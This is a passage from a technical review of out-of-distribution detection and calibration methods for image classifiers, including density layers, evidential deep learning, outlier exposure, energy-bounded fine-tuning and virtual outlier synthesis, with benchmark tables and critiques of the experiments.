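Park and Blei first tried the layers on a regression problem with a gap in the data. The inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4, and the target was the cube of the input plus noise. They compared a small network containing density layers with networks that add noise to weights or signals regardless of density. The uncertainty of the density layers rose in the gap, while that of the other networks was either flat or close to zero. The first layer's energy is lowest in the middle of the gap, for the reason given above, so the rise must come from the hidden layer. Its 50 features probably combine in the gap in ways that did not occur in training.

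They then measured ECE on CIFAR images with two networks, ResNet-14 and the much larger WRN-28, averaging over three random seeds.

| Method | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on every weight | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Variational dropout | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
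| Rank-1 noise | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Density layers | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

With the small network, the density layers' ECE was less than a third of the best competing method's on both datasets. With the large network, this advantage almost disappeared, and the differences of 0.001 and 0.003 were no bigger than the variation between seeds. The large network was still more accurate on CIFAR-100 with the density layers (82.3%) than with the best competing method (81.1%).

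The experiments lack a control network with the same layers but constant noise, which would need only the ηⱼ term. The gain could therefore come from how the noise is tuned rather than from the density, because the density layers learn a separate noise level for every unit, whereas variational dropout used one fixed level chosen from three candidates. A low ECE on familiar images also doesn't show that predictions became less certain on improbable ones.

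A test on unfamiliar images could have shown that, but Park and Blei scored the images in a different way. For the rival methods, they used confidence to distinguish CIFAR images from house numbers. For their own, they took the energy at the last convolutional layer and measured its squared deviation from the average energy of familiar images. The AUROC was 0.893 for the density layers and 0.880 for the best rival with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and 0.800 against 0.681 with CIFAR-100. (The CIFAR-10 result varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.056, so only the CIFAR-100 gap is convincing.)

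These scores show that the energies carry information about familiarity, but not whether the network's predictions on house numbers were any less certain, because the scores didn't use the class probabilities. Images with the same score can also receive different amounts of noise. If the average energy is 100, images with energies of 60 and 140 are equally far from it and count as equally unfamiliar, but the layer adds less noise than usual to the first and more than usual to the second. Fitting the same Gaussian to a rival network's features would have made the comparison fairer.

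### Classifiers that output a distribution over probabilities

A Dirichlet-based classifier outputs a distribution over the possible class probabilities, so it needs only one run per image, whereas density layers need many. For the three animals, it produces three positive numbers, α₁, α₂ and α₃, which define a Dirichlet distribution. If S is their sum, the average probability of class k is αₖ/S, and a larger S concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average.

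Each αₖ can be read as 1 plus a pseudo-count, the number of imaginary examples of class k at this input. The values 51, 51 and 1 describe a picture that looks half like a cat and half like a dog, with 100 imaginary examples in total. The values 1, 1 and 1 describe complete ignorance. The network's prediction is uncertain in both cases, but S is 103 in the first and 3 in the second. So S could separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, as the energy was supposed to do. If αₖ = exp fₖ(x), then the average probabilities are the ordinary softmax and S = exp(−E(x)).

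Evidential deep learning is the usual way to train such a classifier. The first term of the loss rewards probability on the correct class, and a second term with weight λ pulls the distribution towards the flat one, in which every αₖ is 1. But neither term makes S small away from the training data. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, trained an evidential classifier on two crescent-shaped clusters of points and found that it was uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes and confident about points far from both clusters.

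Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, had already tried to fix this by computing the pseudo-counts from a density:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × p(z | k)

Nₖ is the number of training examples of class k, and z is a short list of features that the network extracts from the input. A normalising flow, a density model that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, supplies p(z | k) for each class. With K classes and N training examples, the average probability of class k becomes

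(1 + N p(z) p(k | z)) / (K + N p(z))

Suppose the probability of "cat" based on the features is 0.99. If N p(z) is 97, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97. If N p(z) is 0.03, the probability falls to 0.34, close to an even split. Elflein's model, which adds 1 to each exponential, has the same form. But its exponentials can be large everywhere, whereas a density must add up to one over the whole feature space, so a high value in one region forces low values elsewhere.

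However, this budget applies to features, not images, so like EOW-Softmax, it can't help when the network gives a truck the same features as a cat. The pseudo-counts also depend on the scale of the features. With ten features, halving each one multiplies the density, and so the pseudo-counts, by 1,024, even though the network has seen no more examples.

Charpentier and colleagues train the feature extractor and the flows together, through the classification loss, so density shapes the network during training. Yoon and Kim use density only at prediction. Their method, DAEDL, trains with the ordinary evidential loss and then fits one Gaussian per class to the trained network's features. It rescales the log-density of each new image to a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest value found in the training set and 1 the highest. Finally it multiplies the logits by s:

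αₖ = exp(s × fₖ(x))

This amounts to giving each image its own temperature, 1/s. For logits of 8, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.997 at s = 1, 0.93 at s = 0.5, 0.49 at s = 0.1 and one third at s = 0. The rescaling always gives the least typical training image s = 0, so the classifier assigns every class the same probability for that image even though it was trained on it.

DAEDL was 91.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6% for ordinary evidential training. The area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unfamiliar images by S rose from 79.1 to 85.5 when those images were house numbers, and from 84.2 to 88.2 when they came from CIFAR-100. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, fell from 33.4 to 14.3 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 200 (worst).

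Density was only one of DAEDL's three changes, though. It also replaced the usual formula for the αₖ with plain exponentials, and used spectral normalisation, which limits how far the network can stretch distances between inputs. When Yoon and Kim added the components separately, density raised the score for detecting house numbers by confidence from 80.4 to 85.0 without spectral normalisation, but only from 84.5 to 85.5 with it. Density can't explain the gain in accuracy, because it multiplies all of an input's logits by the same positive number, which leaves the top class unchanged.

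### Whether evidential training measures uncertainty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that evidential classifiers are really energy-based OOD detectors, and that the uncertainties they report have no statistical meaning. The argument starts from a proof that several evidential losses, including Posterior Network's, are the same loss in different notation. For an input with the label y, each one pulls the output towards a Dirichlet distribution with 1 for every class and an extra 1/λ for class y. An ambiguous kind of input appears with different labels, and the best compromise between them is

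αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for that input. With λ = 0.01, the target for an unmistakable cat is 101, 1 and 1, and the target for an even mixture of cat and dog is 51, 51 and 1. The sum is 103 either way, and it would be 103 after a thousand photographs or a million.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, so S cannot be measuring it. Shen and colleagues checked this by training evidential classifiers on increasingly large samples of images. Accuracy rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, a setting the researcher picks, though it should depend only on the data.

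The proof also implies that Posterior Network's loss is lowest when N p(z), the sum of its pseudo-counts, equals 1/λ for every familiar input, common or rare. Training therefore pushes the fitted density towards a constant value over the training features. A network that reached this optimum would violate Park and Blei's criterion, because it would give a rare kind of cat the same pseudo-counts as a common one.

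Evidential training can be linked to energy by treating −log S as the energy. Training pulls this energy towards about −log(1/λ) on familiar inputs, and versions that also train on outliers pull it towards −log K on the outliers. For three classes and λ = 0.01, these values are roughly −4.6 and −1.1. The two-threshold loss of Liu, Owens and colleagues does nearly the same thing if its thresholds are set to these values.

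Several experiments support this reading. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that detection always improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which widens the gap between the two energies. Replacing the evidential loss with a squared error on the logs of the αₖ made little difference. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) defend the approach but report a similar result. Removing the term that pulls the wrong classes' αₖ back to 1 raised their OOD detection score on CIFAR-10 from 82.3 to 84.5. They attribute the success of evidential classifiers to the constant added to each class's score, which lets the probabilities depend on the level of the logits.

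Density did not help much on images in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Posterior Network's AUROC averaged 0.918 over four sets of unfamiliar images, whereas Belief Matching, an evidential method that uses neither density nor outliers, averaged 0.943. A later version of Posterior Network averaged 0.20 with the same measure of uncertainty, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. Density did help on two-dimensional data, where Posterior Network could separate familiar from unfamiliar regions of the plane and Belief Matching could not. The problem with images appears to lie in the features. When the researchers limited Posterior Network to two features and plotted them, the density fell with distance from the training features, as intended, but the network had given unfamiliar images nearly the same features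 as familiar ones.

Shen and colleagues attribute all this to using a single trained network. The same data could have produced many different networks, and they think epistemic uncertainty should reflect how much those networks' predictions would differ. Their proposed remedy, Bootstrap Distillation, first trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training set, and then trains one Dirichlet-based network to reproduce the spread of the 100 predictions. Classifying a new image still takes only one run of the final network. The method's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.949, barely above Belief Matching's, but its advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100. Its uncertainty estimates also shrank as the training set grew.

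The method requires training 100 extra networks, and detection got worse with fewer. It also assumes that the networks will disagree about unfamiliar images, but nothing in their training ensures this. Li and colleagues raise a similar problem for Bayesian methods.

Later work on evidential learning mostly accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) agree that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, but argue that it represents "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities for one fixed network. As evidence, they show that it rises and falls with two standard measures of that spread. This agreement is close to guaranteed, because they compute all three quantities from the same Dirichlet distribution and their own derivation shows that each shrinks roughly in proportion to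 1/S. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to click data, concedes that the method is not expected to represent epistemic uncertainty properly. It uses the method as a heuristic, following an argument by Meinert and colleagues that it gives a reasonable proxy.

### Pseudo-counts that grow with the data

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reach the same conclusion as Shen and colleagues about the fixed total, but keep the Dirichlet distribution and replace the total with something that depends on the data. Among n training examples, the number that fall in a small region around x is roughly proportional to n p(x), and a share p(k | x) of them belong to class k. They therefore set

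αₖ = 1 + n × p(x) × p(k | x)

By Bayes' rule this is the same product as in Posterior Network, but the method trains an ordinary classifier for p(k | x), fits a separate density model for p(x), and multiplies the two only at prediction. The classifier's loss doesn't involve the density, so the classifier need not be a neural network. Carlotti and colleagues prove that if both estimates become accurate as the data grow, the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the true class probabilities.

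| Method | Density model | Where density enters |
|---|---|---|
| Density layers (Park and Blei) | One Gaussian per layer | Training and prediction |
| Posterior Network (Charpentier and colleagues) | One flow per class, on features | Training and prediction |
| DAEDL (Yoon and Kim) | One Gaussian per class, on features | Prediction only |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts (Carlotti and colleagues) | Any, fitted separately | Prediction only |

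The CIFAR-10 experiment used Gaussians fitted to the 640 features of a large image classifier. The Brier score measured prediction quality on familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the measure was the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and an even split over the ten classes, which is 0 for complete uncertainty and 0.9 for complete certainty. The results are averages over four runs.

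| Method | Accuracy | Brier score, familiar images | AUROC: CIFAR-100 / SVHN | Distance from an even split: CIFAR-100 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 0.262 | 0.769 / 0.776 | 0.461 / 0.473 |
| DAEDL | 88.8% | 0.176 | 0.832 / 0.861 | 0.409 / 0.384 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.900 / 0.966 | 0.325 / 0.111 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 96.1% | 0.059 | 0.907 / 0.963 | 0.522 / 0.420 |

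The new method's classifier is far more accurate than those of the other two density methods, which probably explains part of its lead over them. The ensemble detects unfamiliar images about as well as the new method and does better on familiar ones, but its predictions on unfamiliar images are much more certain.

Carlotti and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the density, the AUROC necessarily fell to about 0.50, because the pseudo-counts then add up to n for every image and S contains no information. Removing the classifier did not change the AUROC, so the detection results test only the Gaussians.

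The distances from an even split are more informative because they describe the predictions themselves. Adding the density cut the distance on house numbers from 0.641 to 0.103. If the probability left over from the top class were shared equally among the others, this would correspond to a drop in confidence from about 0.86 to about 0.41. On CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, the corresponding drop is from 0.89 to 0.65. Predictions on familiar images became slightly worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.083 to 0.098. A single temperature for all images could hardly have flattened the predictions on house numbers this much with so little effect on familiar images, so the density must have concentrated most of the flattening on unfamiliar images. This result provides the evidence missing from Park and Blei's detection test, although the method behind it leaves training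 unchanged.

The scale of the pseudo-counts determines how close to uniform the predictions become. When Carlotti and colleagues left out the factor n, predictions on unfamiliar images became almost perfectly uniform, but so did most predictions on familiar images, and the Brier score on familiar images rose to 0.765. The density's units are arbitrary, so n is not obviously the right factor either. Carlotti and colleagues report that their results are robust to rescaling the density and to errors in it.

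A harder test used the light spectra of galaxies and quasars from the LAMOST telescope, with stars as the unfamiliar class. Several methods, including DAEDL, were only as accurate as a classifier that always answers "quasar". The new method matched the ensemble's accuracy of 89.3%, but its AUROC for detecting stars was 0.679, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble. Its predictions on stars were also slightly further from an even split (0.252 compared with 0.239). Carlotti and colleagues attribute the moderate scores to the small training set, which limits the quality of the density estimate, and to the features that stars share with galaxies and quasars.

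## Experiments that train on supplied or synthetic outliers

JEM and the explicit density methods use only the training data to determine which inputs are unfamiliar. The alternative is to supply auxiliary outliers during training. The three-animal network would then train on thousands of unlabelled photographs of trucks, chairs and mountains alongside its labelled photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits.

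### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to divide their probability evenly on such a collection. With K classes, the loss is

cross-entropy on familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x) over outliers

For a truck with logits of 8, 2 and 1, the outlier penalty is 4.34. The penalty is lowest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when the three probabilities are equal. Its derivative with respect to logit k is p(k | x) − 1/K, so a training step lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raises those of classes below it. These changes sum to zero, so if training could move the logits directly, their average would stay at 3.67 as the prediction flattened, and the truck's energy would rise from −8.0 to about −4.8. Outlier exposure therefore raises energy as a side effect of making the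 prediction less certain.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks normally, then fine-tuned them for ten epochs with this loss. For the CIFAR networks, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. They tested the networks on eight other sets of unfamiliar images, using confidence as the score. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. On text, fine-tuning with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised a film-review classifier's average AUROC from 0.616 to 0.893.

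(The paper's FPR95 figures are not comparable with most others. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and count false alarms on familiar inputs, whereas the usual definition fixes the share of familiar inputs accepted.)

### Energy-bounded fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used the same source of outliers and the same fine-tuning schedule, but penalised energies instead of class probabilities. Their two-threshold loss adds a squared hinge penalty for each threshold, which grows with the square of the distance on the wrong side:

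- for a familiar input, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- for an outlier, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The best thresholds for CIFAR-10 were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. The two images from the paper's earlier example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, illustrate how an ordinary network would have to change to meet them.

| Image | Energy | Threshold | Distance on the wrong side | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
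| CIFAR-10 photograph | −11.19 | at most −23 | 11.81 | 139.5 |
| House number, treated as an outlier | −7.11 | at least −5 | 2.11 | 4.5 |

The weight λ is 0.1, so the pair adds 14.4 to the loss. About 97% of that comes from the familiar photograph. Fine-tuning therefore mainly lowers the energy of familiar images at first, which tends to make predictions on them more certain.

The hinge penalty is strong enough to counteract part of what cross-entropy does. At an energy of −11.19, the penalty has the same gradient as a plain energy term with a weight of 2 × 0.1 × 11.81, or 2.36. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of wrong classes, but an energy term with a weight above 1 raises them faster than cross-entropy lowers them. Suppose the network gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck". A small step then adds 1.23 units to the "car" logit for every 1.14 it adds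 to the "truck" logit, so the network becomes slightly more confident in its mistake. Few training images are misclassified by this stage, and the penalty's gradient shrinks as the energy approaches −23.

The outlier penalty stops once the energy of the house-number image reaches −5. By then, the classifier's confidence has fallen only from 0.99 to about 0.92. Outlier exposure would keep lowering it to 0.1.

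The main text of Liu and colleagues' paper swaps the candidate thresholds, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and values from −15 to −27 for m_out, so anyone reproducing the method should use the supplement. It gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, both example images would already be on the right side of their thresholds and the penalty would be zero.

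Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the two energies. The difference settled but the energies did not, as expected, since adding the same constant to every input's energy leaves the difference unchanged. Training was more stable with two thresholds, which fix the level of the energies as well as their difference.

### How much comes from the score, the loss and the extra data

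These are the average FPR95 figures that Liu and colleagues reported in 2020, over six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Network | Outliers in training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Confidence | 51.04% | 80.41% |
| Ordinary | No | Energy | 33.01% | 73.60% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | Confidence | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | Energy | 3.32% | 47.55% |

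The first two rows use the same network, so the 18-point improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the score alone. Outlier exposure keeps confidence as the score and improves on the first row by 42.5 points by training on extra data with a loss that uses them. The last step, from 8.53% to 3.32%, changes both the loss and the score. Separating their effects would require testing the energy score on the outlier-exposure network and confidence on the energy-tuned one.

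Results in an appendix by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the score could account for a good part of it. They kept a network trained with outlier exposure but replaced confidence with the outlier penalty itself, a score that uses all the class probabilities. This lowered FPR95, as they define it, from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10.

The energy loss's advantage has also not held up well in later comparisons. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on a partly different set of unfamiliar images, using two sources of training outliers. The second was OpenImages, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

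| Familiar data | Training outliers | Outlier exposure, average FPR95 | Energy fine-tuning, average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.2% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.0% | 35.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors outlier exposure, because its networks used outliers throughout training, while the energy networks used them only during fine-tuning. Even so, the differences between the losses are small compared with the effect of training on outliers. Without outliers, confidence gave average rates between 53% and 82% on the same tests.

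The extra data also complicate comparisons with JEM. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting house-number images as outliers with energy fine-tuning, against 0.67 with JEM's density, but JEM was trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.2% before fine-tuning, 5.3% after outlier exposure and just under 5% after energy fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran the energy fine-tuning once, with a fixed random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

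### What the losses estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why such different losses perform so similarly. Imagine mixing the training data with an equal number of outliers and drawing an input x from the mixture. The probability that it came from the training data is

r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the training data and the outliers. A classifier trained only to separate the two collections would estimate r(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what each of the other losses produces if training reaches its minimum. Here p(k | x) is the true probability of class k among familiar inputs that look like x.

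| Training method | Output at the minimum |
|---|---|
| Separating training data from outliers | r(x) |
| Adding an extra class for outliers | 1 − r(x) for the extra class |
| Energy-bounded fine-tuning | an energy of m_out − r(x) × (m_out − m_in) |
| Outlier exposure | a probability of r(x) p(k \| x) + (1 − r(x))/K for class k |

With thresholds of −23 and −5, the energy is −23 when r is 1, −14 when r is 0.5 and −5 when r is 0. Because the energy always falls as r(x) rises, it ranks inputs exactly as the separating classifier does and would have the same AUROC and FPR95. The extra class estimates the same ratio as in the analysis of EOW-Softmax, with collected outliers in place of generated ones.

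The last two rows of the table differ in how they affect the classifier's certainty. Suppose an unusual picture has r = 0.1, and that 99% of the familiar pictures resembling it are cats. Outlier exposure gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9/3, or about 0.40. Energy fine-tuning gives the picture an energy of −6.8 but leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.99. It can do this by shifting all the logits by the same amount, which changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the two parts of the loss do not conflict.

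The energy loss does not require an uncertain prediction on an outlier. Some flattening is still likely before the minimum, because gradient steps on outliers lower the top logit most, as the earlier derivative showed, and cross-entropy does not constrain the class probabilities where familiar data never occur. Outlier exposure is a better choice when the softmax output itself needs to be cautious. The alternative is to reject inputs by their energy before looking at the class probabilities.

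Energy has an advantage on inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. For a photograph of the side that is the same in every country, the correct prediction is an even split over the countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to predict an even split for those too, so the class probabilities don't distinguish a coin from a chip. Energy fine-tuning would give the coin an energy near −23 and the chip an energy near −5. Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity in this way was energy's original appeal, and here it depends on information from the training outliers.

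The analysis also shows that a network trained this way learns how probable an input is under the training data *relative to the chosen outliers*. An input that is rare in both collections can therefore have any value of r. If its density is 0.001 under the training data and 0.00001 under the outliers, r is 0.99, and its energy is that of a very familiar input.

Fitting a density without outliers still implicitly chooses an outlier distribution, namely uniform random noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by the training-data density p_in alone is equivalent to ranking them with a classifier that separates the training data from such noise. Noise is so easy to recognise that a network can separate the two well while learning little about how cats differ from trucks.

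All these results describe a network that has reached the minimum with unlimited data. Real networks share layers between tasks, which can also affect outlier detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network with two sets of outputs, one for classifying CIFAR-10 and one for recognising outliers. No part of the loss acted on the class probabilities of outliers, yet the classifier's confidence became a much better outlier detector, with average FPR95 falling from 53.0% to 29.3%. On CIFAR-100 the same setup barely helped (67.6% to 67.2%), and a detector using the classifier's confidence accepted 97.7% of random noise images.

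### Calibration on familiar images

The formulas give different confidences for familiar images that resemble the outliers. Suppose an image in a ten-class problem has r = 0.9 and its most likely class has a true probability of 0.95. Outlier exposure would assign that class 0.865, which is underconfident, and energy fine-tuning would assign it 0.95. But energy fine-tuning starts by greatly lowering the energies of familiar images, which makes predictions more confident, and a few epochs may not bring the network near the minimum. If the network is already overconfident, the bias of outlier exposure could therefore improve its calibration, while energy fine-tuning could worsen it. Only measuring ECE would show which method calibrates better, and Liu and colleagues did not report it.

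Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on a mixture of equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. They used the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In each comparison, they fitted both networks' temperatures to held-out familiar images.

| Familiar data | Temperature scaling alone | With outlier exposure |
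|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

This is good evidence that the networks became less certain on unfamiliar images, which is what outlier exposure trains them to do. It says little about calibration on familiar ones. If confidence on the unfamiliar half fell from 0.6 to 0.2 and every other prediction stayed the same, the measured error could fall by a similar amount. (An appendix adds that using outliers throughout training lowers the calibration error from 9.50% to 6.15%. Those are also the FPR95 figures given two sentences earlier, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.)

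For text, *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports lower ECE than earlier calibration methods in experiments on six datasets. Its method adds one penalty on generated samples close to the training data and another on samples away from it, which serve as outliers. The combined result doesn't show how much the outlier penalty contributes to calibration on familiar text.

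### How the choice of outliers changes the result

A network that learns to separate its training data from a particular set of outliers may pick up any difference between the two, including differences unrelated to the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results show how serious this can be. The table gives the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images when the training data are CIFAR-10.

| Training outliers | No outliers, confidence | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | Separate output for outliers |
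|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.878 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| OpenImages | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.769 | 0.683 |

(The networks without outliers differ because the OpenImages experiments used stronger image augmentation.)

With outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, all three methods did better than confidence at detection. With OpenImages, energy fine-tuning made detection much worse than not fine-tuning at all. Both CIFAR datasets were originally selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, so they share its picture quality and cropping, while OpenImages photographs are larger and had to be shrunk. The network probably learned to recognise where an image came from. A CIFAR-100 picture of an apple comes from the same source as the CIFAR-10 training images, so it has a high r and a low energy, even though the network has no class for it.

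Outlier exposure did not have the same problem. Its confidence combines r(x) with how well the image fits one of the known classes, so it can still be low for the apple when r(x) is misleading. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend such a combined score when the unfamiliar inputs are hard to anticipate. New work can no longer use the better set of outliers, 80 Million Tiny Images, because its creators withdrew it after an audit found offensive pictures in it.

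House numbers make far worse training outliers. A network with a separate output for them learned to recognise new house numbers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.49 on OpenImages and 0.39 on random noise, so the output rated noise as more familiar than real training images. Outlier exposure with house numbers achieved an average FPR95 of 63.7% on other images, little better than the 66.4% of an ordinary network. (The second figure is recalculated, because the paper's table for this experiment has the ordinary network's results under the wrong headings.)

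Hendrycks and colleagues had already studied what makes a good set of outliers. Familiar images with added noise did not work, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When CIFAR-100 classes were the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Using only 50,000 pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset as outliers, instead of the full set, made almost no difference.

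Outliers closer to the training data can also help, since they leave fewer easy differences to exploit. In the text experiments, making the Wikipedia sentences look more like the training text improved detection considerably. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or generated images close to the CIFAR-100 classes, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet. The results favour training on the close images. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave the most difficult outliers extra weight, detection of the hardest cases improved while detection of simple anomalies such as noise got slightly worse.

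### Virtual outliers

Collecting outliers is laborious, and the collection may not suit the task. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead generate outliers as points in the network's feature space, using a method called Virtual Outlier Synthesis (*VOS*).

1. Keep a running store of the last-layer features of recent training examples from each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class, with its own centre but a spread shared by all classes.
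3. Draw 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density as a virtual outlier.
4. Pass the virtual outliers through the final linear layer to get their logits, and compute their energies.
5. Train the network to tell these energies from those of real examples.

The last step uses a logistic loss instead of fixed thresholds. A small extra network φ turns each energy into a score, and the penalties are

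- for a real example, log(1 + exp φ(E))
- for a virtual outlier, log(1 + exp(−φ(E)))

Training lowers φ on real examples and raises it on virtual outliers. The paper introduces the logistic loss as a smooth version of a simpler error count. It prints the error count with the two conditions reversed, but the logistic formula is correct. Du and colleagues consider the lack of thresholds an advantage because there is nothing to tune. Without thresholds, the loss also does not strictly require outliers to have higher energy. Since φ can take any shape, the penalty is small whenever the two groups have distinguishable energies.

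Virtual outliers lie quite close to the training data. With 100 features, a typical draw from a Gaussian is about 10 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about 12.7 away. The method therefore trains the network to form a tight boundary around each class but gives it no examples from further out. The virtual outliers also do not pass through the earlier layers, so they cannot directly train those layers to give a truck different features from a cat.

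Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. They trained a detector on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, and tested it on other kinds of object from the COCO dataset. The energy score gave an AUROC of 0.837 with an ordinary detector. VOS raised this to 0.887, close to the 0.902 that outlier exposure reached with real pictures.

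Varying one component at a time showed that the outliers mattered more than the loss.

| Change to VOS | AUROC on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.887 |
| Squared hinge loss, as in energy-bounded fine-tuning | 0.879 |
| Extra class for the outliers | 0.853 |
| Random noise in feature space as outliers | 0.860 |
| Real features with added noise as outliers | 0.680 |
| Random background regions of the pictures as outliers | 0.660 |

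The CIFAR-10 experiments with VOS used the same six test sets as Liu and colleagues, so its synthetic outliers can be compared with real ones. VOS lowered the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9%, whereas energy fine-tuning on 80 Million Tiny Images reached 3.3%. These experiments measured AUROC, FPR95 and accuracy on the original task, but not the effect of VOS on calibration.

### Unfamiliar images close to the training classes

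Most of these tests used outlier images that look very different from the training data, such as textures and house numbers. The benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates near outliers from far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Training outliers come from classes that appear in none of the test sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC averaged over three training runs.

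| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far | CIFAR-100: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| Ordinary training, energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 |
| VOS | 0.877 / 0.908 | 0.809 / 0.813 | 0.825 / 0.910 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 |

The comparison of roughly 40 methods does not include energy-bounded fine-tuning, so its rank on near outliers under these conditions is unknown. VOS beat the plain energy score only on the far outliers for CIFAR-100. The energy score was no better than confidence on near outliers for two of the three datasets, a much weaker result than in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

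Outlier exposure had the best near-outlier results of any method on both CIFAR datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between its training outliers, which come from ImageNet, and one of the two near test sets, Tiny ImageNet. The other near test set is CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over the two sets was 0.883, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 could be as low as 0.77 if the one on Tiny ImageNet were nearly perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 images, raising the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.757.

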